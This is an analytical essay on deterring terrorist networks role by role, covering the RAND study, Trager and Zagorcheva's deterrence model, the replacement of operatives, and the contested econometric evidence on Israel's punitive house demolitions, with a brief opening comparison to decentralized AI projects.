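# Deterring terrorist networks role by role, and the comparison with decentralized AI projects

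## Why analysts split al-Qaeda into roles after 2001

Role-by-role deterrence is an approach to counterterrorism that focuses on the people a terrorist network depends on other than its attackers. Al-Qaeda, the Islamist organization that carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, needed leaders, fundraisers, recruiters, preachers and people to rent apartments, along with a public willing to look away. Supporters of the approach argue that a government can threaten many of these people because they have a fortune, a family, a reputation or their liberty to lose, even if nothing frightens the suicide bomber. American analysts developed the idea in the years after 2001, contrary to a common official view that terrorists could not be deterred. Decentralized AI projects, which train or run AI models on computers that many separate parties own and link over the internet, pose a similar puzzle.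 They may have no single leader to threaten either, but they still depend on people who fund them, maintain the code and lend the processors.

Deterrence means getting someone to refrain from an act by making it look worse to them than refraining. In the early 1960s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder split it into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something the person values if they act, as when a state threatens to bomb an attacker's capital. Deterrence by denial makes success look so unlikely that the act seems not worth trying. A reinforced cockpit door works this way, as does a government's reputation for never giving in to hostage-takers. Both kinds work through the other side's choice, whereas incapacitation stops people by killing, jailing or disarming them, whatever they or others then choose. The same action often deters and incapacitates. Jailing a financier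 takes him out of business and may also frighten the next one, so a drop in donations afterward will not by itself show which effect caused it.

### Three reasons for thinking terrorists undeterrable

Deterrence suited the Cold War because each superpower had a government, a territory and a population that it did not want to lose, and each knew where to find the other's. Terrorists seemed to differ in all these respects. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005/06) sorts the case against deterring them into three claims, then tries to rebut it.

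One argument against deterrence is that terrorists are irrational, and threats will not deter people who do not weigh costs against benefits. Trager and Zagorcheva found this argument mostly in the popular press. Scholars more often pointed to terrorists' willingness to die. Robert Pape, who studied suicide bombing, described many terrorists as "willing to die, and so not deterred by fear of punishment". The third argument is that a state cannot retaliate against people it cannot find. Richard Betts, a specialist in security policy, wrote that terrorists "lack a return address".

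Officials said much the same. Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, quotes John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, as saying soon after the attacks that people willing to fly airplanes into buildings were "not going to be deterred by anything". President George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy included the sentence "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy."

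The charge of irrationality is the easiest to answer. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and pick tactics that serve them, and deterrence requires only that costs and benefits have enough influence on the decision. The other objections, that terrorists are willing to die and that they have no known location to retaliate against, are harder to answer, but they describe hijackers and leaders in hiding. They don't fit a businessman who sends money while living comfortably in a city where everyone knows him.

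### The RAND study

The most influential version of this reply came out of a study commissioned by Anthony Tether, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He asked how to deter terrorism, and in particular what members of al-Qaeda "hold dear" and how the United States could put it at risk. American nuclear strategists had taken a similar approach to the Soviet Union from the mid-1970s, trying to work out what Soviet leaders themselves valued so that the United States could threaten it. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses worked on the study together for six months and then wrote separate reports. RAND's was *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002).

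Paul Davis and Brian Michael Jenkins shared much of the pessimism. They thought killing or jailing Osama bin Laden was more promising than trying to deter him. They classed him as a Type A terrorist, driven by action or religious commitment for its own sake, whom no concession will satisfy. Type B terrorists have practical political aims and stop when violence is no longer useful to them. Davis and Jenkins considered al-Qaeda's leaders Type A, but many people in the wider system around them Type B.

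Davis and Jenkins thought the question "Can al-Qaeda be deterred?" was badly put, because asked that way, the answer was no. They wanted analysts to ask who might refrain from what, and under what circumstances, which meant considering the organization's members and supporters separately. Their diagram of the "actors in a terrorist system" has eight classes: top leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, external suppliers and facilitators (including financiers), heads of supportive states, supportive parts of the population, and sources of moral and religious support. Davis had drawn up earlier versions of the list for a National Research Council study of the same year, according to a footnote in the RAND monograph.

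Splitting al-Qaeda into roles shows that different members might be deterred in different ways. Bin Laden may have felt that he had nothing to lose, but at least some of his financiers had wealth, family and prestige. A foot soldier who is willing to die in a spectacular attack may be unwilling to die in a failed one, so deterrence by denial could work on him even if the threat of punishment would not.

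Davis and Jenkins then matched the roles with things to threaten. Their table runs, in substance, as follows.

| Role | What the role-holder holds dear | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power; the cause; family, tribe and brotherhood | Turn leaders against each other through disinformation and deception; convince them that attacking the United States undermines their cause; raise operational risks; get governments to stop rewards to terrorists' families, or even withhold privileges from them, and to harass the leaders and punish them economically |
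| Foot soldiers | The cause and excitement; family, tribe and brotherhood | Raise operational risks; use continuing American successes to show the folly of the path; treat families as for leaders |
| Financiers and the like | The cause; wealth, power and life; family, tribe and brotherhood | Discredit the cause within Islam and society; bring about loss of wealth, prison, death and dishonor; treat families as for leaders |
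| Logisticians | (no entry) | Bring about prison, death and dishonor |
| State supporters | Power; their own political goals | Carry out selected strikes and incursions; impose military, political and economic sanctions; shun them; convince them that attacks on the United States undermine their cause; offer other ways to pursue their goals |
| Populations | Survival; bitterness and blame; the cause | Provide hope through a peace process, aid and liberalization; broaden the range of ideas under discussion; remind people "who rides the bigger horse" |
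| Religious leaders | Power and status; personal and family welfare | Discredit them, warn them off, monitor them and shut off their funds; bring about prison, death and dishonor; prevent benefits to families |

The table is a list of ideas, and it has gaps. Recruiters and lieutenants appear in the diagram but have no row. Logisticians have a row, but the space for what they hold dear is blank, so the reader has to infer from the threats that they value liberty, life and honor. Apart from some remarks on leaders and families, Davis and Jenkins did not discuss the entries, which they called "sufficiently straightforward." The table doesn't show whether a threat of ruin has ever stopped a donor, or a threat of prison a forger.

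They were more worried about who would make the threats. "Finding levers is the easy part," they wrote. Many of the firm measures would fall to the Saudi, Egyptian and other regional governments, which had their own reasons for going slowly. The United States might want to deter a financier in Riyadh by threatening his fortune but have no means of its own to do so.

Deterring a network role by role also raises moral problems. Davis and Jenkins rejected the idea that threatening terrorists' families is simple or obviously moral, but they were prepared to see governments withhold travel and business privileges from relatives. They conceded that this was perhaps unfair, but argued that it was much less unfair than violence. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* (Fisher 2007) argues that deterring the elements of a network may be workable in theory, but that the policies it requires would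 conflict with core American values.

Other experts doubted that anyone could responsibly write such a table. The National Research Council's *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002) responded to almost the same question, "What do terrorists value?", but declined to "spin out a list" with matching threats, because terrorists keep their motives secret, outsiders can only guess at them from targets and statements, and the values shift with circumstances and leaders. It said only that terrorists, in general, value their families, comrades, weapons, money and vision of the future. It gave direct threats a limited place and put more weight on third parties, such as governments that a terrorist group trusts more than it trusts Washington.

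The panel's caution seems right for leaders and bombers, whose motives are hard to read, but it applies less to the outer roles. An outsider can easily guess that a rich donor wants to keep his wealth and stay out of prison, though not how much he would give up for the cause.

### Deterrence or influence?

In the RAND study, Davis and Jenkins concluded that deterrence was "too limiting and too naive" a concept for the war on terrorism, which people who cite the study for its list of roles can easily miss. They preferred "influence", a range of measures that they drew as a ladder of ten rungs. The lowest rungs are co-opting people, inducing them with benefits, persuading them and dissuading them. The middle rungs are threats, added risk and disruption, and defeating attacks as they happen. The top rungs are punishing, defeating and finally crushing a group now so that others take note.

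Two of their arguments support this. First, in their reading, governments that overcame deep-rooted terrorism crushed the immediate threat and then changed the conditions that had produced it, and a theory made only of threats leaves out the second step. Second, a deterrent threat implies a promise to leave the other side alone if it refrains. But the United States meant to destroy al-Qaeda whatever it did next, and al-Qaeda knew it, so the United States had nothing to offer in exchange for restraint.

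Davis and Jenkins kept to this position in *A System Approach to Deterring and Influencing Terrorists* (2004), where they describe terrorism as a "system problem" in which classic deterrence is only one influence among many.

Trager and Zagorcheva adopted the list of roles and defended deterrence in the strict sense, quoting the "too limiting" sentence as an example of the view they opposed. Their definition is stricter than RAND's ladder. A deterrence strategy must include a threat or action that increases what the adversary expects to lose from some behavior, and an offer of something better if the adversary refrains. The deterring state itself must impose at least some of that loss. The definition excludes persuasion and foreign aid.

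"Deterring Terrorism: It Can Be Done" argues that whether a state can bargain depends on whom it is bargaining with. The paper sorts groups and supporters by how strongly they value their political goals over life, liberty, property and standing, and by whether the deterring state could live with any of those goals. Where motivation is weaker, as the paper suggests it often is among financiers and state sponsors, ordinary punishment can work. Where motivation is very strong but some of the goals are tolerable, a state can threaten the goals themselves. For example, the American and Philippine governments accommodated some local aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines, and the prospect of losing that accommodation gave the group a reason not to work with al-Qaeda. Where motivation is strong and the two sides' wishes are exactly opposed, no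 bargain exists, and the most a state can expect is to make attacks look futile or to have the group hold off for a while as it prepares something larger.

The disagreement is partly about words, since six of RAND's ten rungs begin with "deter", but it also has practical consequences. Davis and Jenkins wanted the United States to convey that it would pursue its enemies with "no respite, no forgetting, and no quarter". That may well discourage someone who has never given al-Qaeda money, but it removes the reward for stopping for someone who gave last year and is thinking of quitting. If Trager and Zagorcheva are right that every deterrent threat includes an offer, relentless pursuit conflicts with deterring anyone already inside the network.

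### Into American policy

Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel brought the argument for deterring terrorists to the Pentagon. In the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era*, a short notice about a book by the journalists Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker, they report that the book credits them with helping to develop the first government-wide American strategy for deterring terrorist networks. Schmitt and Shanker describe a briefing in which they argued that economic, diplomatic, military, political and psychological efforts could together deter terrorist groups. Kroenig and Pavel (2012) later made the case publicly in *How to Deter Terrorism*. They were answering the many analysts who had held after 2001 that terrorists could not be deterred because they were irrational and willing to accept any loss. By Kroenig and Pavel's account, the strategy entered the 2006 Quadrennial Defense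 Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of its plans, as "tailored deterrence", which means fitting the threat to the particular adversary, including terrorist networks.

How much this changed is disputed. The *New York Times* reported in March 2008 that the Bush administration had ruled out deterring terrorists in its first term and accepted the idea in its second. Knopf thought this overstated the change. He reviewed 22 official strategy documents from the Bush years and found that 21 named deterrence as part of American strategy. The exception was the 2003 strategy for combating terrorism, which weakens his case, but its 2006 revision included deterrence. He also worried that tailoring threats to each adversary could overcomplicate the American message and make it less clear. He preferred greater use of plain public warnings that a specific act, such as an attack with weapons of mass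 destruction, would bring a specific response.

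## When a threat to one role weakens the whole group

A threat to a forger weakens the group he works for only if he stops forging and nobody of similar skill takes his place. A government can frighten off hundreds of would-be attackers without reducing the number of attacks, yet nearly halt a campaign by frightening off two technicians. The effect depends on how each person weighs the threat and on how many others could do his job.

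### What stops one person

According to Trager and Zagorcheva, an individual terrorist or supporter refrains when the expected harm from punishment outweighs the expected benefit of an attack. In symbols, he refrains when q × C is greater than p × B, where q is the chance that he is detected and punished, C is the harm punishment would do him, p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the value he puts on success.

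Suppose a man values a successful attack at 100, and on the eve of the attack its chance of success is 0.5. Going ahead is worth 50 to him, so to deter him, the expected punishment, q × C, has to exceed 50. If he thinks the police have an even chance of catching him, the punishment itself must be worse to him than losing 100.

The rule treats a likelier punishment and a harsher one as interchangeable, since doubling either doubles the product, but people may not weigh them equally. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Wolfowicz and colleagues. According to that study's title, more arrests and convictions deter terrorism, but longer sentences do not. If that holds generally, a government would do better to catch more forgers than to jail each one for longer.

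The threat must also be believable, which depends partly on whether the government has a reason to carry it out. After the hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, the hijackers were taken into custody, but Italy released the leader of the group responsible. Trager and Zagorcheva attribute this to Washington's unwillingness to accept the diplomatic consequences of pressing the Italians. A government concerned only with that one man may reasonably decide that he is not worth a quarrel with an ally, but if it also wants to deter future hijackers, it has more reason to press the ally. They conclude that when deterrence fails in a particular case, a policy of deterrence can call for more aggressive action than a policy of plain force.

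The promise to leave people alone if they refrain must also be believable. The rule as stated leaves this out because it assumes that a man who refrains won't be punished. If r is the chance that he is punished anyway, he refrains when (q − r) × C is greater than p × B. Suppose acting brings an expected punishment of 60 and an expected benefit of 50. He refrains if quitting would free him from punishment. But if he expects a punishment of 20 even after quitting, perhaps because the police already have his name, acting adds only 40 to his expected punishment, and he goes ahead.

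A stronger threat can deter less if it makes the promise of safety in return for restraint harder to believe. Trager and Zagorcheva give a Cold War example. Extra nuclear weapons may tempt their owner to strike first, so the other side has less reason to think that restraint will keep it safe and more reason to strike first itself. Relentlessly pursuing past donors likewise makes it harder for them to believe that stopping will keep them safe.

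### Threatening the early steps

An attack takes a long time to prepare, and Trager and Zagorcheva argue that governments should direct their threats at the early steps. Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, was planning and recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996. Over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas, accommodation and flight lessons, chose targets and kept recruiting. Each step gave the police something to detect, and success was far less certain at each step than on the morning of the attack.

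At the planning stage, the same invented man has only a 0.05 chance of success. The plan is then worth 5 to him, so an expected punishment of just over 5 is enough. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that early steps are often the hardest to detect, but even if the police have only a one in ten chance of catching him, a punishment he rates slightly above 50 would deter him. That is half the punishment needed on the eve of the attack, when the police were five times as likely to catch him.

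The discount does not deter someone for whom success is worth almost anything. If they value success at 10,000, even a plan with a 0.05 chance of success is worth 500 to them. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore recommend early threats mainly for the less motivated parts of a network.

Their rule counts only the benefit of a successful attack, and they do not discuss the benefits people get from a terrorist group whether or not an attack succeeds. Davis and Jenkins listed excitement and brotherhood among the things that foot soldiers value, and a recruit enjoys both from the day he joins. If belonging to the cell is worth 20 to him, the threat at the planning stage has to exceed 25 rather than 5. The same goes for a donor who gives because it raises his standing among his neighbors. The threat needed to deter such people is still smaller early than late, but by much less than the example suggests.

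Early steps also look innocent. Many people take flying lessons or rent an apartment with friends, so police who act on such signs will sometimes punish people who planned no attack. That raises r, the chance of punishment for those who refrain, which reduces the advantage of acting early.

### Whether somebody else can do the job

Trager and Zagorcheva note in a footnote that deterring particular individuals reduces what a group can do only where the supply of people willing to fill their roles is a constraint. They thought this supply often constrained contemporary terrorist networks "to only a limited degree", so they wrote about deterring whole classes of people a group cannot do without, such as financiers in general.

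Another example with invented numbers illustrates this condition. A group needs 10 bombers and has 500 volunteers. If the government deters 90 percent of them, 50 remain for the 10 places, and the group carries out as many bombings as before. The government would have to deter more than 98 percent to leave even one place empty. The same group needs 3 bomb-makers and has 4 people who know how to do the work. If the government deters 2 of them, output falls by a third, whereas deterring 450 volunteers did not reduce it at all.

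The replacement pool for a role, the people able and willing to fill it if its present holder stops, is hard to measure from outside, but leaked ISIS personnel files gave researchers a look at one. In *Choosing to Fight, Choosing to Die*, Evans, Milton and Young (2020) studied the files of just over 4,000 foreigners who joined ISIS, the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, mostly between 2012 and 2014. After crossing from Turkey, each had filled in a form that asked whether he wanted to be a fighter, a suicide bomber or a "suicide fighter", who attacks with guns and does not expect to return. About 11.4 percent, or roughly 450 people, chose a suicide role.

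Foreigners who joined the group's predecessor in 2006 and 2007 volunteered for suicide missions at a far higher rate, 56 percent. Evans and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because ISIS was by then winning territory and promising recruits a new life there, which appealed to people who wanted to live. Their explanation does not involve any government threat. The supply of suicide volunteers depended heavily on what the group offered recruits, and even at the lower rate the pool was large. However, the forms record what people asked for at the border, and commanders could later have given them other work.

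Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, assume that the pool of possible operatives is often small, because few people are willing to become terrorists even in populations that believe deeply in the cause, and every new recruit is a security risk. This is in tension with Trager and Zagorcheva's footnote, but both can be right about different groups. ISIS held territory and could process strangers at a border post, whereas a clandestine cell in a hostile city has to consider whether each volunteer is an informer. A role may therefore have hundreds of candidates in one organization and hardly any in another, and a government has to find out which kind it faces before deciding whom to threaten.

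### Why groups depend on people who might quit

Threats to particular roles can work because leaders can't fill every job with zealots. In his chapter *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies* (2007), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro criticizes almost all government-sponsored reports, and much of the theory, for treating terrorist organizations as groups of equally committed purists. He describes two ways less committed members accumulate. People who survive for long in a terrorist network tend to be those who did not volunteer for the most dangerous missions. And because raising money or arranging supplies is less risky than leading a cell or carrying out attacks, the middlemen who do this work also tend to be less committed.

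Threats may work well against financiers and logisticians, though perhaps only for a while. If low risk attracts less committed people to these roles, raising the risk should drive them out first and leave the roles to people who care more about the cause. There would be fewer of these people, and they would be harder to deter.

The most committed members do not always take the most risk. *Who Is More Violent in Extremist Groups* compared leaders and followers among 1,331 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. The leaders were more committed to their groups' ideologies but less likely to commit violence. A government should not assume that everyone who avoids violence is half-hearted.

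Terrorist leaders have to delegate planning, fundraising and recruiting to people who often disagree with them about how to serve the cause, as Shapiro (2008) explains in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*. Those who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. The Provisional Irish Republican Army's Active Service Units, for example, pressed for attacks when the organization wanted fewer. Members underground also have different information from their leaders, and isolation can lead a cell to value action for its own sake.

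Keeping such people in line requires communication and records, which the police can find. Shapiro calls this a tradeoff between security and control. In 1986 French police seized a cache of documents belonging to ETA, the Basque separatist group, at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan damaging raids. The following year they caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure. Al-Qaeda also had trouble keeping senior members in line. In the late 1990s its military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to the explosives expert Abu Khabab to complain, among other things, about airline tickets. Abu Khabab had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest.

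Money makes the tradeoff worse. In Shapiro and Siegel's *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, leaders delegate financial and logistical tasks to middlemen, but security concerns keep them from monitoring the middlemen fully, and some of them skim money. The model is meant to explain why operatives are often short of cash in organizations that seem to have plenty. Shapiro's *108 terrorist memoirs, analyzed* (2014) gives the example of Ngigu Kabiro, who bought guns in Nairobi for the Mau Mau, the rebels against British rule in Kenya. Kabiro added a large commission and worried that his supervisor would find out.

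Threats against middlemen can therefore hurt a group even if nobody resigns. The leaders must choose between watching their treasurer closely, which leaves a trail, and watching him less, which costs them money. But a threat can be less effective against a middleman who works partly for money. He may respond to a higher risk of prison by taking a bigger cut, and the group will keep him if it can afford to.

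Terrorist leaders cannot easily dismiss an operative. In Shapiro and Siegel's model of a group with a fixed number of operatives, the leader would like to use the best one every time, but an operative who knows he will always be chosen has little reason to try hard. The leader therefore benefits from keeping a few mediocre operatives and using them now and then, which makes the threat of being passed over real. If this is right, a government that scares off a mediocre bomb-maker harms the group by more than the loss of his work, because the leader also loses a way to make the best one try hard.

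Of the 90 terrorist memoirs that Shapiro and Siegel read, 57 reported significant problems of this kind. In Shapiro's later set of 108, 35 percent described disputes over money or logistics, and 47 percent described problems with discipline. Few Islamist terrorists write memoirs, so the figures reflect Irish and European groups more than al-Qaeda, but al-Qaeda's captured letters contain many similar quarrels.

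### Who leaves

If commitment varies by role, people in some roles should leave more readily than people in others, and studies of former terrorists support this. *Terrorist Transformations* (2022), which drew on autobiographies and interviews, found that leaders and people in violent roles were less likely to leave because they had invested more in the group and had fewer alternatives outside it. Leaving was more likely when the demands of one role clashed with those of another (role conflict) or when a role demanded more than its holder could manage (role strain). Altier (2021), summarizing the same line of research in *Returning to the Fight*, says that leaders and violent operatives have a harder time leaving than people in logistical or support roles.

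These findings support the idea that people in the outer roles are easier to deter. They also fit the case for early threats, since new members have invested little in the group. They extend the argument about offers as well, because if a lack of alternatives keeps people in, a government that makes it impossible for former members to find work helps the group keep its members.

This evidence is much weaker on whether threats cause people to leave. Altier's data cover 185 periods of involvement by 85 people in more than 70 groups. People usually left because they were disillusioned with the group's strategy, its leaders or their own daily tasks, or because of burnout or the strain of living in hiding. Attractions outside the group mattered less, and a change of beliefs played a large part in only 16 percent of departures. Government pressure may well contribute to burnout and the misery of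 living in hiding, but someone who leaves because he is sick of his comrades has not been weighing the risk of prison against the benefits of an attack. The samples are also small, and there is no control group of members who stayed.

### Telling fear from removal

Deterrence is just as hard to tell apart from incapacitation. Sin separates them by purpose, writing that a state's actions count as deterrence when they are meant to prevent a group from acquiring, for example, nuclear or chemical weapons, but not when they are meant to defeat it. This distinction is not enough, because a raid that destroys a group's laboratory keeps it from acquiring chemical weapons without changing anybody's mind.

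Better evidence would be a change in the behavior of people in the same role whom the government did not act against. Suppose 20 fundraisers each bring in $10,000 a month, and the police arrest five of them. If the other 15 carry on as before, the group's monthly income falls from $200,000 to $150,000, and the arrests explain the whole drop. If income falls to $90,000, the other 15 are bringing in an average of only $6,000 each, and the absence of the five alone does not explain the further $60,000 drop.

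Fear might explain the drop, but several of the 15 may have relied on a courier who is now in jail, or they may be raising as much as ever and hiding it better. Comparing them with similar fundraisers in a country whose police made no new threat would help test these explanations. Timing also helps, because people can react to a threat as soon as they hear of it, while incapacitation begins with the arrest. If the government later drops the threat and the free fundraisers go back to their old totals while their five colleagues are still in prison, fear is the more likely explanation.

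Good conduct under monitoring proves little unless it can be compared with conduct without monitoring. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Indonesia, made members report their travel expenses to spot corruption, and the leaders never had a problem with corruption. As Shapiro notes, the members may have been honest, or the reports may have deterred them from cheating. To find out, the leaders would have had to excuse some members from reporting and see whether their expenses went up.

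## Suicide bombers and the demolition of their families' homes

The suicide bomber is the hardest role in a terrorist network to deter, because nobody can punish him after a successful attack. Davis and Jenkins still thought that governments could influence him, either by making his mission likely to fail or by changing what he expects to happen to his family.

Davis and Jenkins base their case for threatening failure on the record of past terrorist groups. They point to foot soldiers' reluctance to die in a failed attack and to the caution of leaders, whose power depends on seeming to win. Imperfect defenses can therefore deter, but it matters how they fail. Davis and Jenkins distinguish a defense with "open doors" from one that works only some of the time, at random. Suppose a building has two entrances and enough guards for one. If the guards always stand at the same entrance, a bomber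 who has watched the building will use the other and run no risk. If they switch unpredictably, he has an even chance of meeting them whichever entrance he chooses.

Davis and Jenkins drew a diagram of four beliefs behind a bomber's willingness to die in an attack on civilians. The would-be martyr is certain that the act is righteous, and he is so dismayed by the future he expects that he feels he must act. He believes that he will receive a heavenly reward, and that his loved ones will benefit from his death, or at least will not suffer unreasonably for it.

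Governments can challenge the first three beliefs only by persuasion, perhaps with the help of Muslim clerics, but they can act to make the fourth false. Palestinian bombers of the time had good reason to expect that others would honor and pay their relatives. Davis and Jenkins had proposed blocking such rewards, but Israel went further and destroyed the families' homes.

### What the army did

Israel's power to demolish homes comes from Regulation 119, a British emergency regulation of 1945. It lets a military commander confiscate and destroy any house in a town, village or street if he is satisfied that some of the people living there have committed violent offenses. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) report in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* that the Israeli army demolished almost 1,400 houses in the late 1960s, after it occupied the West Bank and Gaza Strip, and almost 500 between 1988 and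 1992, during the first Palestinian uprising. The army gave up the practice in 1998.

The army resumed demolitions during the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000. On October 23, 2001, it destroyed the home of Sa'id al-Hutri, who had killed 21 people in a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv. The cabinet made the policy official in July 2002, just after an attack at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem killed nine. By the end of 2005 the army had demolished 628 houses as punishment, which had been home to 4,073 people.

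Most of the 628 houses were the homes of suspects other than suicide bombers, whom the army accused of planning attacks, dispatching bombers or helping a cell. There were 150 suicide attackers in the whole period, so even one demolition for each of them would account for less than a quarter of the total. About half of all the suspects were still alive, in prison or on the run, when the army demolished their houses. The policy therefore threatened people in several roles, including some who expected to live to see the demolition.

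The threat of demolition also gave relatives a reason to intervene. Israeli officials defending the policy cited cases in which families had contacted the army to stop a son's attack and save the house. If such cases were common, the threat could have prevented bombings without changing any bomber's mind. Officials conceded that nobody could know how many attacks the policy had prevented.

In February 2005 the defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, stopped the demolitions after a committee set up by the army chief, Moshe Ya'alon, recommended ending them. Fallah (2023), in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, writes that the committee found the policy ineffective as a deterrent. Udi Shani, who led the committee, denied this to The New Republic and said its reasons were moral and to do with public relations. If he is right, the army stopped for reasons other than a belief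 that the threat of demolition had failed to deter attacks.

### Whether attacks fell

Benmelech and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the effect. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organization, had recorded the date, place, size and number of residents of every house demolished as punishment. The Israeli Security Agency had data on all 150 suicide attackers, including where each had lived. The economists divided the West Bank, Gaza and East Jerusalem into 16 districts and the uprising into 63 months, for 1,008 district-months in total. They then tested whether a district with more demolitions in one month sent fewer bombers in the next.

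Violent districts have more demolitions and produce more bombers, so a simple comparison between districts would mislead about the effect of demolitions. Nablus, for example, had 109 demolitions and produced 42 bombers, while Jericho had one demolition and produced none. The economists therefore compared each district with its own average and adjusted for how violent each year was overall. In some versions they also adjusted for curfews, Palestinian deaths, unemployment and schooling.

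With these adjustments, each additional demolition multiplied the expected number of bombers from that district in the following month by 0.941, a fall of 5.9 percent. Benmelech and colleagues usually report the change for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical variation in demolitions, which was 2.04 houses. Since 0.941 to the power of 2.04 is about 0.883, that increase went with 11.7 percent fewer bombers.

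The average district produced about 0.15 bombers a month (150 / 1,008), so a 5.9 percent cut is less than 0.01 of a bomber. On these figures, the army would have had to demolish about 114 houses in an average district to prevent one bombing, and about 25 in Nablus, where the rate was much higher.

The effect was also short-lived. It shrank toward zero when Benmelech and colleagues repeated the calculation with demolitions from two to six months earlier. Demolitions in other districts of the same region had no significant effect.

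If demolitions work by deterrence, it is odd that their effect was local and faded with time. The policy applied everywhere, so a man in Hebron had as much reason to fear for his family's house after a demolition in Jenin as after one nearby, and no less reason two months later. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be shortsighted. They also mention a psychological idea that humiliation, such as walking past a neighbor's ruined house every day, makes people passive. That would reduce attacks, but not through deterrence, because nobody would be weighing a threat.

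In either case, the comparison measures the effect of recent local demolitions and provides little evidence about the policy as a whole. If would-be bombers had believed in the threat equally in every month and district, the number of volunteers would have been lower throughout, and month-to-month comparisons would not have detected the reduction.

The drop could also have come from incapacitation. If the army demolished houses while it was arresting or killing the local cell, attacks would fall until the group built another. To check, Benmelech and colleagues left out the 20 cases in which the army demolished a house in retaliation for an attack from the same locality within the previous month. These demolitions coincided most with other military action, as measured by Palestinian deaths. The estimate hardly changed, and they concluded that the effect was deterrence. But deaths are an imperfect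 measure of the army's activity, because soldiers can arrest a whole cell without killing anyone, and the economists had no arrest figures by district.

Even if the effect was deterrence, it's unclear whom the army deterred. In 103 of the 114 cases in which the economists knew where the local commander who sent the bomber lived, the commander and the bomber came from the same district. So a fall in bombings from Nablus might mean that fewer men volunteered, that commanders held back, or that families intervened. Frightening off volunteers would matter only if commanders could not easily replace them.

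### Demolitions that had nothing to do with the owner

The army also destroyed houses because of where they stood. For example, it cleared land along Gaza's border with Egypt to stop arms smuggling, and near Israeli settlements and roads to deny cover to snipers. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions precautionary. They had data on 1,172 of them from 2004 and 2005, all but 25 in Gaza. These demolitions displaced more than 10,000 people whom the army did not accuse of anything.

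Suicide attacks rose after precautionary demolitions. Each additional house demolished was associated with about 5 percent more bombers in the next month, and an increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 percent more. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that violence against known offenders works and that indiscriminate violence backfires. In theory, a family that loses its home because of its location could not have saved it by staying out of the conflict, so the demolition adds a grievance without giving anyone a reason to refrain from violence.

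The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The result is statistically significant only when the economists leave out Rafah, the border district in southern Gaza, which they treat as an outlier. Rafah had more than half of the precautionary demolitions but produced only one suicide bomber in the entire uprising, so excluding it removes the district that fits the theory worst. The remaining data cover less than two years, when the whole territory produced only 28 bombers. A version of the analysis that traces bombers to individual towns and villages shows no significant rise.

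### The dispute over months and years

Belal Fallah of Palestine Polytechnic University has also disputed the main result, that attacks fell after punitive demolitions. He reanalyzed the same data and calls the result "spurious" in the version published in *Defence and Peace Economics* (Fallah 2024). His main objection is that Benmelech and colleagues adjusted for the overall level of violence in each year rather than each month, even though they measured both demolitions and attacks monthly.

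The events of 2002 show why it matters whether an analysis adjusts for each month or only for each year. Suicide attacks fell from 14 in March to 3 in July, and demolitions rose from 7 in June to 54 in December. At the end of March, the army launched Operation Defensive Shield, sending 30,000 troops into the main Palestinian cities of the West Bank. Arrests rose from an average of 180 a month before the operation to 485 a month afterward. An adjustment for 2002 as a whole treats March and December alike, so it can credit the demolitions with a fall in attacks that the invasion caused. Adjusting for each month removes the influence of anything that affected all districts at the same time.

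Such events can bias the result in either direction. During a ceasefire in the summer of 2003, attacks and demolitions both fell, which would hide a deterrent effect rather than create a false one.

Fallah also obtained monthly arrest figures for each district from the Palestinian Commission of Detainees and Ex-Detainees Affairs. The table below gives the main district-level estimates from both sides. The ranges, calculated from the published estimates and standard errors, show roughly which values are consistent with the data.

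| Analysis | Adjusts time by | Change in bombers per extra demolition | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benmelech and colleagues, whole uprising | Year | −5.3% | −8.7% to −1.7% |
| Fallah, whole uprising | Month | −1.9% | −8.6% to +5.3% |
| Benmelech and colleagues, from May 2002 | Year | −4.6% | −8.8% to −0.2% |
| Fallah, from May 2002, arrests added | Year | −3.3% | −7.1% to +0.5% |
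| Fallah, from May 2002, arrests added | Month | −4.6% | −13.8% to +5.6% |

Over the whole uprising, adjusting by month instead of by year cuts the estimated effect by about two thirds and leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The text of Fallah's working paper gives the new coefficient as about 0.002, which would be practically zero, but the figure used here is the −0.019 in his table.) Adding arrests while still adjusting by year changes the estimate less.

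Fallah's conclusion that punitive demolition "is not a deterring factor" is stronger than his estimates support. The ranges in his monthly estimates include zero, but they also include the original estimate, and in the last row his estimate is the same size as the one he criticizes, only much less certain. With 150 bombers spread over 1,008 district-months, adjusting by month may leave too little information to detect an effect of 5 percent. It would also hide any deterrence that a demolition caused across the whole territory in the same month. His reanalysis does show that the original finding depends on a debatable choice about how to adjust for time, so a court or an army should not treat it as settled.

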